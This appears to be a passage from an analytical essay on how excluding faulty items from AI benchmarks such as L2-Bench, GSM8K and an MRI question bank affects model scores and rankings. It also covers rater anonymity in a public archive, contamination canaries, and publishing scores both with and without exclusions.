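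Radau's question bank went through nine rounds of AI-assisted screening, and Radau then checked the flagged questions against textbooks and manuals. A small number were retired because they were duplicates or near-duplicates, fell outside the benchmark's scope, or needed clinical verification. Others were recategorized, reworded for clarity or given better wrong options. The screening notes are in an audit trail in the project's repository, and the paper reports only the outcome. That is a sensible division, but the paper could easily have said how many questions were retired for each reason, rather than just "a small number."

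The cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a separate dataset called GSM8K-Platinum. The original is still public, so anyone can compare the two and find the questions that were removed or changed. L2-Bench had no public version before July 2026, so outsiders have nothing to compare the release with.

### Whether to publish the archive

Edgell and colleagues planned to anonymise the ratings before analysis and keep them for five years after publication, but removing names may not be enough to hide the raters' identities. The results paper's acknowledgements name dozens of practitioners, often with their employers, and 70 of the 221 who took part came from 35 countries, an average of two per country. If the archive listed each rater's country and job next to the ratings, their colleagues could work out who had given a rubric a 1. Comments can also identify people,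 for example when a teacher describes a particular school.

A public archive could give each rater an arbitrary code and leave out the country, or replace it with a region. The codes would still allow severity corrections, which only require knowing which ratings came from the same person. Reviewers would have to record in their reasons whether a local objection came from someone who works in that country, because the codes would not show this. The team also let participants withdraw their data after learning how the blind comparison worked. Any deadline for withdrawal has to pass before publication, because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

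AI developers may also train their models on published items, deliberately or not, and later scores will then partly measure memory. Radau withholds the whole MRI question bank for this reason. Publishing only the retired questions would be risky, because a retired near-duplicate would reveal the question it resembles. But because the questions are secret, an outsider who reads that one was retired as out of scope cannot check whether they agree.

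This worry matters little for L2-Bench because the team has already published all 1,000 scored items in full. It relies on other precautions, including a "canary" (a unique string that lets developers find the dataset and leave it out of their training data) and a set of similar items held back for detecting contamination. Excluded items don't count towards anyone's score, so leaking them would do less harm than publishing the scored items. The exception is an item the team hopes to repair and restore, which should probably either stay private until then or go back in with substantially new wording.

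Access can also be partly open. Anyone who agrees to share their contact details can access *L2-bench inspect-ai logs*, a repository of records from nine models' runs on the benchmark, according to its landing page. The same arrangement might suit an archive that includes comments.

### The arithmetic of exclusion

A system's L2-Bench score is the average of its scores on the individual tasks. When *k* of *N* items are removed, the new score is

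new score = old score + [*k* ÷ (*N* − *k*)] × (old score − average on the removed items)

Claude Opus 4.7 leads the L2-Bench ranking with 85.5%. If reviewers removed 50 of the 1,000 items and the model had averaged 60% on those, its score would rise by 50/950 × 25.5 = 1.3 points, to 86.8%. Depending on how the model did on the 50 removed items, its new score could range from 84.7% (full marks on all of them) to 90.0% (zero on all of them).

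Excluding faulty items is less likely to change rankings than scores, because those items usually lower every system's score. GPT 5.4 is second with 84.1%, 1.4 points behind Opus, which adds up to 1,400 points over 1,000 tasks. Removing 50 items can erase that lead only if Opus outscored GPT 5.4 on them by an average of at least 28 points per item.

| Neighbours in the ranking | Lead | Average lead on 50 removed items that would erase it |
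|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 | 1.4 | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 | 1.1 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 32B | 13.0 | Impossible |
| Qwen3 32B and Magistral Small | 15.1 | Impossible |

(No lead above 5 points can disappear, since a system can be at most 100 points ahead on an item.)

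If the 50 items were selected at random, only the sixth pair would be at any real risk. The published standard errors imply about a 2% chance that Kimi would lead Haiku by at least 6 points on those items, or less if the two models tend to do poorly on the same tasks. For the top pair, the chance is practically zero.

Flagged items are not a random sample. The unanimous-preference trigger flags items on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a better answer than the reference, and a related model may do well on the same items. If the team removed 50 of these items, on which Opus averaged 95% and GPT 5.4 averaged 90%, Opus would lose some of its best results, but its overall lead would shrink only from 1.4 points to 1.2.

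Exclusion affects the scores for single competencies more than the overall score. Edgell and colleagues write in announcing the release that the smallest competencies have about 80 tasks each. If a model scored 25.5 points below its average for one of these competencies on ten of the tasks, removing those ten would raise its score for that competency by 3.6 points and its overall score by about 0.3. A school that wants an AI system for giving feedback would look at the score for that competency, and exclusions that hardly affect the overall ranking could mislead it.

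The competency would also count for less in the overall score, because it would have 70 of the 990 remaining tasks, and its share would fall from 8.0% to 7.1%. If models find the competency difficult, every overall score would rise a little, even if the removed items were no harder than the competency's other items. Replacing excluded items with new ones from the same competency would avoid this.

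### Measured effects

The validated subset gives a rough test of how stable the L2-Bench ranking is. Scoring the models on only these 504 items removes the other 496, about ten times as many as the protocol allows. No model's score changed by more than 1.8 points, and the ranking of all nine models stayed the same. Some gaps between models did change; for example, GPT 5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.7 points to 0.2.

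Opus scored 87.3% on the sampled items and 85.5% overall, so it must have averaged about 83.7% on the rest. Two random halves should differ by around 0.7 points, and a difference of 3.6 would almost never arise by chance. The six models ranked below Opus also scored 2.6 to 3.6 points higher on the sampled half, while Qwen3 32B scored about the same on both halves and Magistral Small scored lower on the sampled one. Edgell and colleagues do not discuss these differences. If the team revised sampled items after reading the practitioners' comments, clearer tasks and fairer rubrics might have raised the scores. Alternatively, the sample may have been less random than intended. A list of revisions would show which explanation is right.

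The results paper also reports scores on the 267 hardest tasks, on which each of the top three models scored below 80%. From those scores, we can calculate what would happen if reviewers mistook all 267 for faulty tasks and excluded them. Opus would rise to 89.9%, GPT 5.4 to 88.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.3%. Every model would look more capable than it is, but the ranking would change only at sixth place, where Kimi and Haiku would tie at 83.7%.

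A different kind of benchmark gives a similar result. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models that judge which of two answers is better. (This is a different team from the one behind the wireless mathematics benchmark.) GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each of 2,092 questions, then a flawed one with a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. It also rated how subtle each error was, from 1 to 5, and if the rating was below 4, it wrote a new flawed answer, up to three times.

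For 431 of the questions, about one in five, the error never became subtle enough, but the researchers kept these items. Dropping all 431 changed no result by more than 2.4 points. For a result calculated over the whole set, a 2.4-point change means that a judge's accuracy on the dropped items differed from its accuracy on the rest by about 12 points.

Cleaning GSM8K affected far fewer questions but, as Truong and colleagues report, moved DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom of the ranking to second place.

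The faults affect scores in different ways. An error that is too obvious makes a question easier for every judge, but the expected answer is still correct, so better judges do not lose marks for judging well. When a question has a wrong key or two defensible readings, a strong model can lose marks and a weak one can gain them. Marking problems like the rejected "$7.00" can have the same effect, since a model's formatting habits have little to do with its mathematics.

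GSM8K's scores are also crowded together near the top. When models get nearly every sound question right, the faulty questions can account for most of their errors. An invented example with 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty, shows how the order can reverse:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct on 950 sound questions | 945 | 930 |
| Marked correct on 50 faulty questions | 10 | 30 |
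| Score with all questions | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Score without the faulty ones | 99.5% | 97.9% |

The weaker model makes four times as many real mistakes but still scores half a point higher on the full set. It gets 15 fewer of the sound questions right, so it needed an advantage of 30 percentage points on the 50 faulty ones to draw level, and here its advantage is 40 points. The top scores on L2-Bench are around 85%, which leaves more room for real differences, but the gaps between some neighbouring models are just as small. L2-Bench's remaining faulty items will matter more as models improve and scores approach 100%.

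The largest change in any score is therefore a poor summary of an exclusion's effect. A shift of 2.4 points doesn't alter the ranking if every system's score moves by the same amount, but if only one system's score moved, it would be enough to put the third-placed model on L2-Bench ahead of the first.

### Scores with and without exclusions

A developer can easily publish scores from both before and after exclusion. If only the scores after exclusion are published, readers have to trust that the removals did not favour anyone, while the scores before exclusion are based partly on items that experts consider faulty. If systems rank in the same order on both, as they probably would for L2-Bench, nobody needs to argue about the individual decisions. Otherwise, readers can look at the items that changed the order and judge for themselves.

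L2-Bench already has most of what this requires and is missing only a list of which items were flagged and why. The results paper gives four versions of the ranking (all items, hard items, validated items, and scores adjusted for answer length), and a fifth without the flagged items would fit in the same table. Anyone with the logs from the nine models' runs could also recalculate the scores for any selection of items.

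If developers choose which items to exclude after seeing which systems got them wrong, the exclusions depend on the systems being ranked. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* has the same problem with one of its two sets of hard items, the 245 items that at least one of the tested judges got wrong. The researchers therefore built a second set of 139 items without looking at the judges' errors, and checked their main findings on it. A benchmark's developers can avoid the problem more easily by fixing the list of exclusions before they run the systems. Items found to be faulty later can go on a second list, with its own line in the results.

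Sometimes a flag covers too much of a dataset for the flagged items to be excluded. Radau found that in 84.9% of the multiple-choice MRI questions, the correct option was more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one, so a model could do well by picking long answers. Removing these questions would have left about 205 of 1,355, so Radau kept them and compared accuracy on the two groups instead. Among the harder questions, the five models were between 8.3 and 20.0 points more accurate when the correct option was conspicuously long. Given this gap, the headline accuracies of 93% to 97% are probably inflated, although Radau acknowledges that the long-option questions may also be easier for other reasons.

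Every published score also needs a version number. Edgell and colleagues have committed to regular, versioned updates, so a model tested next year may face a slightly different set of items. Suppose version 1.1 dropped 50 items on which models average 60%. A new model that scored 86.5% on version 1.1 would seem to have beaten Opus, which scored 85.5% on the earlier version, but Opus would score 86.8% on version 1.1. The team could prevent this mistake by recalculating old scores from the logs each time it removes items. If it revises items, it would have to run the old models on them again, because their recorded answers were to the old wording.
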